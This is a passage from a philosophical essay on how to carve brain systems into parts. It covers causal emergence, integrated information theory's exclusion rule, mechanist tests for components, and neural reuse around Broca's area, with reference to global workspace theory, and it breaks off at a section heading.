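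Causal emergence can occur in deterministic systems. One of the 2013 examples is a network of six units, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. Its effective information is 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits after grouping, because many states of the full network lead to the same next state. Hoel suggests that neuroscientists could measure effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons until they find the grain at which it peaks.

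### How often should we set state 8?

The two scores for the eight-state machine come from different experiments. We set state 8 in one trial out of eight at the fine grain, but in one trial out of two at the coarse grain. Suppose we also set it half the time at the fine grain, and set each of the other seven states one time in fourteen. Starting in state 8 then doubles the chance of ending there, from 1/2 to 1. Starting in any other state doubles the chance of ending in each of those seven states, from 1/14 to 1/7. Each doubling is worth 1 bit, so the fine description now scores 1 bit, the same as the coarse one.

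| How often we set state 8 | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| One trial in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| One trial in two | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have the same score in each experiment. The coarse description appears to score higher only because Hoel compares its score in the second row with the fine description's score in the first.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this objection about a similar machine in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, and calls the whole effect "a normalization issue". Under the same experiment, the fine description can never do worse than the coarse one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

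In Hoel's second example, states 1 to 7 still lead only to one another, but with differing probabilities. State 1 never leads to state 6 or 7, whereas state 4 leads to one of them three times in seven. The fine description scores 0.81 bits and the two-state description scores 1, so effective information favours grouping all seven. But if we set state 8 half the time in both descriptions, the fine description scores about 1.15 bits and the two-state description still scores 1. Grouping the states discards real differences in what they do, and its higher effective information doesn't reflect that loss.

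Hoel defends equal frequencies by comparing them to a randomized trial, which keeps the usual frequency of a cause from distorting the estimate of its effect. But a trial can give a drug to half the patients or a tenth and still be random. Randomizing stops other causes from influencing who gets the drug but doesn't determine how many patients should get it.

His other reply is that natural conditions may sometimes drive a system with equal frequencies at some coarse grain, as the experimenter does. Aaronson answers that they could also produce many other frequencies. If the frequencies come from a system's surroundings, the best grain depends partly on those surroundings. A brain's best grain might then change when its owner moved from a forest to a city, though this would still be a fact about the world rather than the analyst.

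Hoel also appeals to channel capacity, Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a channel can carry when the sender uses the best possible mix of inputs. Capacity depends only on the machine, but it is 1 bit for both the coarse and fine descriptions of the first eight-state machine, so it is no reason to prefer the coarse one. A simpler reason to group states 1 to 7 of that machine is that they have the same transition probabilities, so telling them apart doesn't help anyone predict its future, however often we set each state. This justifies grouping the seven states in the first machine but not in the second.

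### More informative for whom?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that a coarse description can be more informative but denies that it reveals any extra causation. Anyone who intervenes on a group of states must also intervene on the fine states that make it up, and nothing changes at the coarse grain without a change at the fine grain. He argues that the coarse description improves our ability to explain and predict. He suggests treating effective information as a way of finding real patterns in Dennett's sense, which exist whether or not anyone uses them.

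This reading saves more of Hoel's theory than it might seem to. A global workspace theorist needs only a fact about which groups of neurons count as specialists, not specialists with causal powers beyond those of their neurons. Real patterns can supply such a fact. But as we have seen, a system can contain several real patterns at once, so this reading doesn't support a single correct grain.

In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) reply to doubts about effective information by testing more than a dozen other measures of causation. They find causal emergence with all of them, under many assumptions about how to apply them, and effective information is the most conservative. The effect therefore does not depend on one formula. But they also explain that the measures agree because coarse descriptions can make transitions more reliable and reduce the number of states that lead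 to the same result, and all the measures give higher values when this happens. So the measures are not independent in the way that Wimsatt's test of robustness requires.

### From one best scale to several

Hoel (2025) has since revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which lists the reliance on effective information as one of two unresolved problems with the original version. He does not concede Aaronson's point, since he thinks effective information underestimates causal emergence. But the new version looks for the set of scales that each contribute something to how the system works, rather than for one best scale.

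Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, develop this into a hierarchy. They report that even simple systems have several contributing scales, though usually only a small fraction of the enormous number possible. Some systems are "top-heavy", with most of the causal contribution at coarse scales, and others are "bottom-heavy". *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the journal version of Hoel's paper, argues that most possible descriptions are poor, such as one that groups a computer's logic gates at random.

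This amounts to a move from the single-carving view to the plural-carvings view. Unlike conventionalism, the revised theory still excludes most ways of grouping a system's states, but it yields a list of right grains instead of a single one.

In later work, other researchers kept effective information but, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), also required that coarse states predict fine ones to a prescribed accuracy. That should exclude groupings that discard too much detail, but the analyst again has to choose a number, in this case the required accuracy.

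### Only the maximum exists

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Tononi first proposed in 2004, still holds that a system has a single best grain. The theory, a rival to global workspace theory, starts from features that its defenders take every experience to have, such as being unified and having definite contents, and infers what a physical system must be like to support one. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) extended the search for the best grain from effective information to the theory's own measure.

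That measure is integrated information, written φ. Roughly, we measure how strongly the current state of a set of units constrains the set's own past and future. We then cut the set into parts where the cut changes this constraint least, and φ is the size of that change. Two circuits that never exchange a signal have a φ of zero when taken together, because cutting between them changes nothing.

Under the exclusion rule, a set of units is conscious, and is called a complex, only if its φ is higher than that of every other set that shares any units with it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, apply the same rule to grain. The units in a brain might be regions, neurons, molecules or something finer, and might change state over minutes or microseconds, but only the "winning" grain counts. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024)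 adds that the rule divides any system completely into non-overlapping complexes, which is the most definite version of the single-carving view.

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) work out how to apply the rule when several small units may form a larger one. They call the units at the grain the rule selects intrinsic units. Each must have exactly two states, because they think a unit with more would import distinctions made by its smaller components. A larger unit must also have a higher φ than anything made from a subset of its components. It doesn't need a higher φ than larger sets, since it is only a part of a complex.

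One of their examples has four units in two pairs, all switched off. The chance that a unit will be on at the next step is 0.05. This rises by 0.01 if the unit itself is on, by 0.1 if its partner is on, and by 0.8 if both units in the other pair are on. A single unit has a φ of 0.004, a pair 0.044, and all four together 0.020. Each pair may therefore count as one larger unit, which we can treat as on when both its members are on. The system of two larger units has a φ of 1.004, far higher than that of any set of the original four.

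These larger units don't have boundaries in Simon's sense, because the strongest influence on each unit comes from the other pair. The pair is a good unit because its two members respond to the same things.

Aaronson's worry about frequencies also applies here. If we set the four units at random, both members of a pair are on in a quarter of the trials. Marshall and colleagues set each larger unit on and off equally often, so both members are on in half of the trials. Some of the increase from 0.044 to 1.004 may come from this difference in frequency.

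### Searches, ties and thresholds

The rule requires a maximum over every possible grain, and the number of grains grows extremely fast. For a larger unit made from k components observed over τ steps, there are 2^(2^(τk)) − 2 ways to assign its two states. Two components over one step give 14 ways, but four components over two steps give about 10⁷⁷. In an example with eight units, Marshall and colleagues test one promising assignment for four components over two steps and find a φ of 1.118. They can conclude that some coarse grain has a higher φ than the original units, but not which grain has the highest. They say the theory can offer at most heuristic guidance for real brains.

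This difficulty doesn't refute the single-carving view, because there may be a fact even if nobody can compute it. Ties are a more direct problem. In the same example, the best set of original units has a φ of 0.135, and so do other sets that are equivalent to it by symmetry. A complex must have a strictly higher φ than any system it overlaps, so none of the tied sets that overlap would qualify. Here the coarser system has a higher φ than all of them, but without such a system the rule wouldn't pick out any one of them.

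Another worry is that a tiny change can reverse the result when φ values are nearly tied. Marshall and colleagues describe four units, each with a strong link to one neighbour and a weaker link to another. The strong link raises the chance that a unit switches on by 0.6. When the weaker link raises it by only 0.01, two weakly linked units have a lower φ together than one of them has alone, so they cannot form a larger unit. When the weaker link raises it by 0.25, they can. At some value in between, a tiny change in the weaker link determines whether they can form one. When two overlapping sets of units have nearly equal φ, an equally tiny change could determine which of them is a complex, and therefore conscious.

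A defender can reply that a sharp border may still be objective. If two mountains are almost equally high, removing one rock could change which is the highest, but there would still be a fact about which one is. This is a good answer to the charge that the border is arbitrary. But the second-highest mountain still exists, whereas under the theory, the second-best set does not exist as an entity in its own right. That stronger claim rests on the theory's principle of maximal existence, according to which only the candidate that exists most actually exists.

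The calculation also starts from a list of the smallest units, which Marshall and colleagues define as the finest units that someone can observe and manipulate. Someone who started from the independent sums and differences of A, B, C and D, instead of the units themselves, would find no integration. The theory uses two-state units, which excludes that exact case, but the example shows how much the result can depend on the list.

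### Can global workspace theory borrow the rule?

A global workspace theorist might want to use the exclusion rule to find specialists without accepting the rest of integrated information theory. The rule would make the specialists' borders independent of anyone's interests. Because φ depends on a system's current state, those borders could also shift from moment to moment, as Dehaene and Naccache think the borders of the workspace do.

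Suppose that each specialist is a complex. Global workspace theory also needs a larger system in which the specialists receive broadcasts, and that system overlaps with every one of them. When systems overlap, the exclusion rule allows only the one with the highest φ to be a complex, so the larger system and the specialists can't both be complexes. The theory needs both at once, so it can't use the rule in this way.

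Intrinsic units are no better as specialists. Each has only two states, so a face specialist could not signal to the rest of the brain which of three people it had recognized. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the brain's intrinsic units might be minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex, which change state about every 30 milliseconds. Minicolumns are much too small to serve as specialists.

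A theorist could keep φ as a measure and drop the claim that only the maximum exists. Marshall and colleagues allow something similar for scientists who study how the brain works rather than what it experiences. They call parts with a higher φ than most finer or coarser alternatives "extrinsic units", and think these probably include proteins, synapses, neurons and tightly connected groups of neurons. Such parts could overlap and contain one another, so specialists and the larger system could both exist. But the theorist would then have parts at many levels, and φ, like compression, would supply only candidates for specialists.

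## The heart, the synapse and parts defined by what they help explain

Another way to choose among candidate parts is to ask what each one helps to explain. Philosophers known as the new mechanists have developed this idea since the 1990s, mostly for biology. Biologists explain events by describing mechanisms. They rarely derive events from laws of nature, which is how many earlier philosophers thought explanation worked. In a widely cited paper from 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce some change. When a muscle contracts, for example, the entities include calcium ions and protein filaments, and the activities include the release of the ions and the sliding of the filaments past each other.

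A mechanism is always a mechanism for something we want to explain. To explain how blood circulates, we have to mention the heart's muscle, which squeezes the blood, and its valves, which stop the blood from flowing back, but not the sound the valves make when they shut. But to explain how a doctor finds a leaking valve with a stethoscope, we have to mention the sound and the chest wall that carries it to the instrument.

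Dewhurst and Isaac's *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* uses the history of research on the heart to show how an idea about function can guide the search for parts. The ancient physician Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, so he concluded that the wall down its middle was a filter. William Harvey later compared the heart to a pump, and could then explain what its muscles did. Galen's case also shows that someone who chooses a function can still be wrong about the parts, because the wall of a healthy adult heart doesn't let blood through, regardless of what we want the heart to explain.

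### Who decides what a part is for?

Craver's account of functions builds on the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 account, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. We say that the heart's function is to pump because we are interested in how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, concludes that functional description is "ineliminably perspectival", because it ultimately depends on an observer's decision about what matters in the system. He still thinks neuroscientists need such descriptions. Saying that the heart is for pumping can be shorthand for why hearts exist, for what an account of the heart's own parts has to explain, or for the heart's place in the circulatory system.

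According to Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, a realist can hold that the parts don't depend on us even if the functions do. On this explanandum-relative view, scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it precisely, the boundaries of the mechanism behind it no longer depend on them.

William Bechtel goes further, writing in 2015 that it is scientists "who impose boundaries" on the entities and activities in nature (quoted in Kaiser). He drew on the neuroscientist Shimon Marom's argument that many processes in living things have no characteristic time scale. If a brain's processes run at every speed, it lacks the gap between fast and slow changes that divided Simon's building into rooms, and we have no basis for deciding which slow influences to leave out. Bechtel still regards sharply bounded mechanisms as a useful idealization.

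Kaiser objects that if the boundaries don't exist, then the mechanisms don't either, which leaves a world of loose entities and activities. But a world without sharp boundaries can still have a lot of structure. If some slow influence contributes a thousandth as much to circulation as the valves do, that ratio is a fact about the body, even if a scientist has to decide whether it is large enough to count. Marom's argument is therefore a better reason to think that boundaries are vague than that scientists impose them.

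### What belongs to a mechanism?

Even after we have settled on circulation as the explanandum, we need a rule for deciding what belongs to its mechanism. Kaiser reviews several.

Natural boundaries, such as skin and cell membranes, are the simplest guide to what belongs to a mechanism, but lying inside one is neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of it. The mechanism of muscle contraction includes chemical messengers outside the muscle fibre's membrane, and the fibre contains many things that play no role in contraction.

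Craver also requires a component to have a stable cluster of properties. Many components do, such as the proteins that move ions across membranes, which keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. But Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, explains why stability is a poor test. Almost everything has some stable properties, so a weak requirement excludes almost nothing. Requiring maximum stability would exclude proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and leave only the basic parts of physics.

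Kaiser objects that Simon's criterion, the strength of interactions, would require researchers to choose a threshold and can't exclude side effects. For example, the sound of the heart depends strongly on the movement of the valves but does nothing for circulation. This is a good reason not to use interaction strength to decide what contributes to the phenomenon being explained, but it doesn't count against using it to decide where one object ends and another begins. Kaiser herself thinks it may be crucial for identifying populations and ecosystems. Her objection therefore applies to modules understood as parts with a job, rather than as parts with a boundary.

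Other philosophers use the INUS condition, which J. L. Mackie introduced to analyse causes. It is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A heart valve qualifies because it can't circulate blood by itself, but the rest of the heart can't do so properly without it. The whole heart is sufficient, given blood and vessels, but not necessary, because an artificial pump could replace it. But this test relies on what regularly occurs together. The valves make a sound whenever they shut, so circulation follows the sound as regularly as it follows the shutting, and the test can't distinguish them.

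### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver set out a test called mutual manipulability, which uses two experiments to separate a mechanism's components from side effects. In the bottom-up experiment, we stimulate or inhibit a part of the system and see whether the phenomenon we want to explain changes. In the top-down experiment, we trigger or alter the phenomenon and see whether the part's activity changes. If both change, the part is a component of the mechanism.

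| Candidate | Explanandum | Does changing the part change the whole? | Does changing the whole change the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart valve | Circulation | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the valve | Circulation | No | Yes |
| Heartbeat | Completing a word from its first letters | Yes | No |

The sound fails the bottom-up experiment because muffling it wouldn't affect the blood. The heartbeat is only a background condition for completing words because it fails the top-down experiment. A person whose heart stops can't complete words, but completing words makes little difference to the heart. By the same reasoning, Craver concludes that the increase in blood flow that brain scans detect during a mental task isn't part of the mechanism, since preventing it wouldn't stop the person from doing the task.

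As Craver words it, a part is irrelevant only if both experiments fail, which leaves the sound and the heartbeat undecided. In practice he treats one failure as enough.

The top-down experiment has a more serious problem. Craver requires it to be an ideal intervention, a notion he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. To show that one thing affects another, an experimenter has to change the first without also affecting the second by a separate route. If a drug lowers a patient's fever and independently relieves a headache, we can't conclude that the fever was causing the headache. But nobody can change how the heart pumps without changing what some of its parts do. Anything that makes the heart pump faster therefore also affects the parts by a separate route, so the top-down experiment can never meet Woodward's standard. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation,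 and Demarcation*, say that this makes the test either absurd or empty, depending on how its logical form is read.

### Matched experiments

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 with a revised test. They describe the explanandum as an input and an output, and look for components in the causal chain between them. In the four-unit example, the input could be the lamp coming on and the output could be the read-out showing that it is on. To find out whether the pair A–B is a component, we would do three experiments:

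1. Turn the lamp on while silencing A and B. The read-out should change.
2. Activate A and B while the lamp is off. The read-out should show the lamp.
3. Turn the lamp on and leave the network alone. The read-out should show the lamp, and A and B should become active.

The activity of A and B also has to match across the experiments, so that we don't produce the output with activity the lamp never causes. An interchange intervention is a good way to do the second experiment, because it gives A and B the activity we recorded when the lamp was on.

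This version avoids the impossible intervention, since we can turn a lamp on without directly touching A or B. Baumgartner and Casini reply that it also abandons what made Craver's original theory distinctive. The original theory treated being a component as a special relation between a part and a whole, but this version only requires the part to lie on a causal route from input to output.

They also point out that passing the test is sufficient for being a component, but not necessary. Both of a person's kidneys are components of the mechanism that regulates the concentration of the blood plasma, but removing one has no effect because the other compensates. The test can show that a part is a component but never that it isn't, so we can't use it to establish that a count is complete.

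Baumgartner and Casini's other main complaint is that "causally between" is unclear. Suppose it means that a signal can pass from the lamp through A to the read-out. They construct a network in which all the experiments succeed although no signal ever takes that route. In a simplified version, the lamp affects A only in a warm room, A affects the read-out only in a cold room, and B carries the lamp's signal. A can then pass all the experiments if we do them at different temperatures. Baumgartner and Casini also describe a solution, which is to hold the background conditions steady, block the route through B, and see whether the lamp still affects the read-out.

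Parts that stay the same while the mechanism works are a harder problem. Craver and his co-authors count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the pedals' axle in place, as a component of the mechanism by which pedalling moves the bicycle. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so it isn't causally between the pedalling and the movement. If the bracket counts anyway because the mechanism needs it, gravity and the friction of the road seem to count too. We could require components to be parts of the bicycle, but the revised test was meant to avoid relying on a whole with parts.

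Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they proposed in 2017, which uses the impossibility of ideal interventions to define components. Roughly, the components of a phenomenon are the members of a minimal set of its spatio-temporal parts such that nothing can cause a change in the phenomenon without also changing at least one member of the set. This must remain true however many further causes we consider. Under this definition, both kidneys are components but the bracket isn't. No finite number of experiments can prove that a set meets the definition, but repeated failures to change the phenomenon without changing a member of the set are evidence that it does.

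### A neuron in four quarters

All these tests start with a candidate part. Franklin-Hall argues that the tests don't determine which candidates to start with, and calls this the carving problem for theories of mechanisms.

Her example is a neuron that releases a chemical signal at one end when it receives one at the other. According to the textbook explanation, the incoming chemical opens channels in the neuron's membrane and sodium ions flow in. This opens more channels further along, and the process continues down the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. But we could cut the neuron into four chunks of equal length and say that each chunk changes the next until the fourth releases the chemical. This account is true and describes real causes and organized parts, but it looks like a bad explanation.

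Franklin-Hall finds that the quarter-neurons pass the mechanists' tests. Several kinds of instrument can detect their properties. (An electron microscope shows how dense the material is at each point, but a scientist has to decide how to divide the picture into parts.) The quarters keep the relevant properties as long as the neuron works. They also pass the mutual manipulability test, because disrupting any quarter can stop the release, and a signal to the neuron changes what every quarter does.

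Mechanists could insist on the parts that biologists use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognize as one. It may give the right list, but it doesn't explain why that list is right.

*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) offers the more informative reply that good parts are those that stand in robust explanatory relations. Ion channels, for example, help explain how neurons signal, how some poisons work and why certain mutations cause disease, whereas quarter-neurons seem to explain little. This resembles Wimsatt's idea that real things show up in several independent ways. It also moves away from the explanandum-relative view, because a part now has to help explain many explananda instead of one.

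Someone who holds the explanandum-relative view can instead ask for a more precise explanandum. The quarters are almost useless for explaining why a drug that blocks sodium channels silences the neuron, because the drug affects one ingredient of each of them. But lengthwise segments are quite good parts for explaining why cooling the middle of the neuron delays the signal, and neuroscientists who simulate neurons often divide them into short segments. On this reply, the quarters looked absurd only because we were expecting an account of the chemistry. However, Franklin-Hall's original explanandum, the link between the incoming chemical and the outgoing one, doesn't determine which of the two divisions to use, so choosing an explanandum doesn't always determine a single set of parts.

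### Neurons on two levels

Mechanists usually arrange parts in levels. The heart is a component of the circulatory system, its muscle is a component of the heart, and so on down. Craver and Bechtel add that causes operate only within a level. For example, the eye as a whole interacts with light, and the reaction of its light-sensitive pigment is part of the eye's response, not a cause of it.

Dewhurst and Isaac argue that nobody can consistently hold both that these levels are real and that functions depend on the observer. When we give a component a function, we pick out some of its causal interactions as its inputs and outputs. Because causes operate only within a level, whatever supplies the inputs or receives the outputs has to be on the same level as the component. The choice of function therefore determines the levels, so if functions depend on the observer, the levels do too.

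Their example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence one another through electric fields instead of synapses. Researchers first demonstrated it in the 1940s. In 2019, Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues reported that slow waves of activity could still spread through tissue from the hippocampus after the team cut the tissue to rule out synaptic transmission. They also used a computer model to show how electric fields could carry the waves. Researchers still dispute how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain.

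Suppose neuron 1 signals to neuron 2 across a synapse. They are on the same level because they interact. Now suppose neuron 2 also belongs to a group of neurons whose combined activity makes up an electric field, and this field changes when neuron 1 fires. The field is one level above neuron 2, because neuron 2 is one of its components. But the field also acts on neuron 1, so those two are on the same level. Neuron 1 is therefore on the same level as neuron 2 when we explain the synapse, but above it when we explain the effect of the field.

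Dewhurst and Isaac state the rule that this breaks precisely. Let F(x) be everything that contains x or that x contains, through any number of steps. Let [x] be everything that x interacts with, directly or through a chain of interactions. Levels are strict only if, for every x,

F(x) ∩ [x] = ∅,

which means that nothing is in both sets. For neuron 2, the field is in F because neuron 2 is a component of it, and also in [x] because neuron 2 interacts with neuron 1, which interacts with the field.

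One might object that neurons cause a field rather than make it up. In that case, the field and both neurons interact at the same level, and the levels don't conflict. The example therefore counts against strict levels only if the neurons are parts of the field, which is debatable. If they are, the problem remains whatever one thinks about functions, since the rule doesn't refer to an observer. A similar problem could arise for the global workspace. In Dehaene and Naccache's account, circuits can join and leave the workspace, so a circuit that belonged to it while receiving its broadcast would be interacting with a whole that contained it.

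Dewhurst and Isaac offer two solutions and disagree about which is better. One author would keep Craver's view of functions and give up strict levels. Causes and relations between parts and wholes would still be real, but they would no longer have to correspond. The other would keep the levels and look for functions that don't depend on an observer. For example, if evolution selected synapses to carry signals but never selected the effects of electric fields, the levels we find by studying synapses would be the real ones.

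### Functions fixed by the past

Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, argues that biologists often use "mechanism" in a narrower sense than Craver's. In this sense, a system is a mechanism for something only if doing it is the system's function, and researchers can't make something a function just by being interested in it. Myasthenia gravis, for example, causes paralysis by disrupting receptors in the muscles. Craver could speak of a mechanism for the paralysis, as he does of mechanisms for drug addiction. Garson would say that the receptors are part of a mechanism for contraction, and that paralysis results when that mechanism stops working. He cites the biologist George Williams, who thought that a fox's paws are clearly not a mechanism for making paths through snow.

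This restricts what we can find a mechanism for. The heart would have no mechanism for being diagnosed by stethoscope, because its sound doesn't have that function. Whether this also restricts how we divide a mechanism is less clear. Carrying signals is a function of the neuron, and each quarter contributes to it, so the restriction doesn't seem to rule out Franklin-Hall's quarters.

Garson allows several theories of what gives a system its function. According to the best known, a part's function is what similar parts did in the organism's ancestors that helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. Garson has since extended this account to include other kinds of selection, such as learning and the pruning of synapses. Under the extended account, if experience strengthened the link between A and B because together they tracked the lamp, tracking the lamp would be the pair's function, even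 if nobody ever studied the pair.

These theories make functions independent of our interests, but they have the odd consequence that two physically identical systems could have different functions because they had different pasts. Suppose a perfect copy of a human brain came into existence by chance. If specialists are parts that evolution or learning shaped for a job, the copy would have none, and global workspace theory would imply that it wasn't conscious, even though it would behave exactly like the original. Some philosophers accept conclusions of this kind, but most versions of global workspace theory describe only how a brain works now, not how it came to work that way.

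*Teleological Functions*, a post on a philosophy blog, favours an alternative that defines functions by their contribution to goals. Dewhurst and Isaac describe a version in which the goals include the organism's survival, so a part's function depends on what it does now. They doubt that this solves the problem, because it leaves unexplained why survival is a goal that an organism can fail to reach, rather than just one of the many things that may happen to it.

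The explanandum-relative view doesn't require the system to have a history or a natural goal. The analyst chooses the explanandum, but the experimental results don't depend on the analyst. If silencing A and B stops the read-out from showing the lamp, that is true even for someone who studies only the buzzer, and it would also be true of a copy of the network that came into existence a moment ago. An analyst who said that C and D carried the lamp's signal would be wrong.

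The quarter-neurons example shows how precisely we have to specify what we want to explain. A global workspace theorist who wants to explain how information spreads through the brain could use either cortical areas or equal cubes of tissue, since each cube also receives signals and passes them on. If the theorist instead wants to explain why an injury leaves someone unable to recognize faces but still able to read, equal cubes will usually do worse than cortical areas, because some cubes will contain both tissue that matters for recognizing faces and tissue that doesn't.

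## Broca's area and brain regions with several functions

Neurologists tried to identify the brain's parts by studying the effects of injuries long before anyone could scan a living brain. Their best-known result is Broca's area, a region low in the left frontal lobe that textbooks have long described as responsible for producing speech. Researchers now disagree about where its borders lie, whether it is one part or several, and what it does.

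### Two patients who lost their speech

In April 1861, the surgeon Paul Broca examined a patient called Leborgne, who had been unable to speak for about twenty years. Leborgne seemed to understand most of what people told him, but he answered almost every question with the syllable "tan". He died a few days later, and Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong, could say only a few words, and Broca found damage in nearly the same place. He concluded that this part of the brain produces articulate speech.

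Broca kept both brains instead of dissecting them, and in 2007 a team led by Nina Dronkers scanned them. The damage went much deeper than the surface Broca had inspected and reached fibres that connect the front and back of the brain. In Lelong's brain, the damage covered only part of what anatomists now call Broca's area. The two men may therefore have lost their speech because of broken connections or because of damage to several parts at once.

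Later cases show the same pattern. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, report that people usually recover fairly quickly from limited damage to the brain's language areas. Lasting problems typically require extensive damage that includes the fibres between those areas.

### From damage to function

A brain injury can take away one ability and spare another even when neither has its own part of the brain. Suppose that speaking and understanding draw on one general resource, of which a healthy brain has ten units, and that speaking needs eight units while understanding needs four. An injury that destroys three units leaves seven, so the patient can no longer speak but still understands.

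No injury to this imaginary brain could leave speech fluent but comprehension poor. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with that pattern, like those Carl Wernicke described in 1874. They call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, and it rules out the simple single-resource explanation.

To conclude that each ability has its own part, they also have to assume that the two patients' brains had the same parts before the injuries, and that the surviving parts kept working as before. It helps if the damage stays within one part, but damage from strokes often doesn't, because it follows blood vessels.

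The psychologist Max Coltheart argued in 2001 that the success of this method supports the idea that the brain has separate modules, since injuries wouldn't otherwise cause such specific losses. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, calls the inference weak and cites a 1995 simulation by David Plaut. Plaut's network had a pathway that led from written words to rough meanings, and a set of "clean-up" units that pushed each rough meaning towards the nearest known one. Damage to the pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up units did the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the network had no part dedicated to either kind of word. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because they had more features of meaning. The dissociation was therefore a reliable sign that the network had two different parts, but a poor guide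 to what each part did.

### One region, many tasks

Anderson thinks that most brain regions have several functions. He calls this neural reuse, and proposes that evolution and learning often build a new ability out of circuits that already serve an older one. One of his examples is Broca's area, which is involved in language. Researchers have also found it active when people prepare movements, recognize or imitate actions, imagine someone moving, and listen to music.

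To find out how common reuse is, Anderson collected 1,469 experiments that used fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood flow. In each experiment, researchers had subtracted brain activity during a control task from that during the task of interest, which should remove whatever the two tasks shared, such as seeing words on a screen. Anderson sorted the experiments into eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language and mathematics, and assigned each of the 10,701 reported activations to the nearest of 998 small brain regions.

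Of these regions, 968 were active in at least one domain, and 92 per cent of those were active in two or more, with an average of 4.3. When Anderson divided the cortex into 66 larger regions, the average was 9.1 out of 11 domains. The large regions had more chances to be active in many domains, because each received about 160 activations, compared with about 11 for each small one. A large region may also contain several parts with different functions, and the same could be true of a small one.

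Anderson concludes that regions are not dedicated to single high-level tasks. But he allows that a region may always perform the same low-level operation, which he calls its working, and that many abilities may use it. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked for the working of a small patch near the back of the left frontal lobe that is active when people attend to their fingers and when they think about numbers. They found 80 tasks that activate it, of which 60 were cognitive, 11 involved action, 7 perception and 2 emotion. Many of these tasks required people to keep items in order, so one possible working is ordered storage.

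If different abilities share regions, something else has to distinguish them. Anderson and Penner-Wilger compared the networks of regions that tend to be active together in each of ten domains. They measured the overlap between two networks as

D = 2s/(n₁ + n₂),

where s is the number of items the networks share, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in each. Two networks of ten regions that share six therefore have an overlap of 0.6. The average overlap between domains was 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for links, meaning pairs of regions that tend to be active together. A region apparently works with different partners in different domains. The figure for regions is less impressive than it looks, because random networks of the same size had an overlap of 0.50. Their overlap for links was 0.14, so the real networks shared fewer links than chance would predict.

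If a specialist is a partnership between regions, one region can belong to several specialists. A method that puts each region in exactly one group, as maximizing Q does, could not find specialists that share a region.

However, a region can be active without contributing to the task, as Klein (2010) objects in *Redeployed functions versus spreading activation*. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev give the example of judging the meaning of pictures. Healthy people's language areas become somewhat active during this task, but people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do it.

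Global workspace theory gives another reason why a region active in many domains may still have only one function. If the workspace broadcasts to every specialist, a specialist may respond to information outside its speciality just because it has received it.

Interfering with a region gives better evidence of what it does than observing its activity. Anderson cites experiments in which stimulating the left angular gyrus, a region further back in the brain, disrupted people's awareness of their fingers and their ability to compare numbers. That is hard to explain as a side effect of broadcasting, although the stimulation may have reached two neighbouring parts with different functions.

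### Several structures for one function

Different structures can also do the same job. In 2001, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally called this degeneracy and distinguished it from redundancy, in which the structures are identical. The genetic code is degenerate, for example, because different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid.

Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to the brain in 2002. Suppose, in the four-unit example, that A and B can each carry the lamp's signal to the read-out without the other. Silencing one of them then doesn't stop the signal, so researchers have to silence both to find out what they do. A brain with 360 cortical areas has 64,620 pairs to test, and researchers who study stroke patients can't choose which areas are damaged.

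When damage does cause a loss, the evidence is better, but it shows only that this patient had no working alternative. Other people may have one. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev note that after left-hemisphere damage in early childhood, a language network can develop in the right hemisphere, with no discernible effect on how the person uses language.

Reuse and degeneracy together make the mapping between structures and functions many-to-many. In 2005, Price and Friston suggested that the names we give to functions are part of the problem. Researchers usually take their list of functions from psychology and then find that regions don't match it. Price and Friston proposed looking instead for a label that fits all the tasks that activate a region. Their example was a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that many researchers associate with recognizing written words. It is also active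 in tasks such as naming pictures and reading Braille, so they suggested its function is to integrate sensory information with movement.

This approach avoids Gall's mistake of fixing a list of faculties before looking at the brain. But a label can become so broad that it fits many regions and no longer helps predict which tasks will activate a given one. The approach also assumes that the region's borders are right. If the region is really two adjacent regions, one that processes sentences and one that does arithmetic, a single description of both will name a function that neither has.

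### A border inside Broca's area

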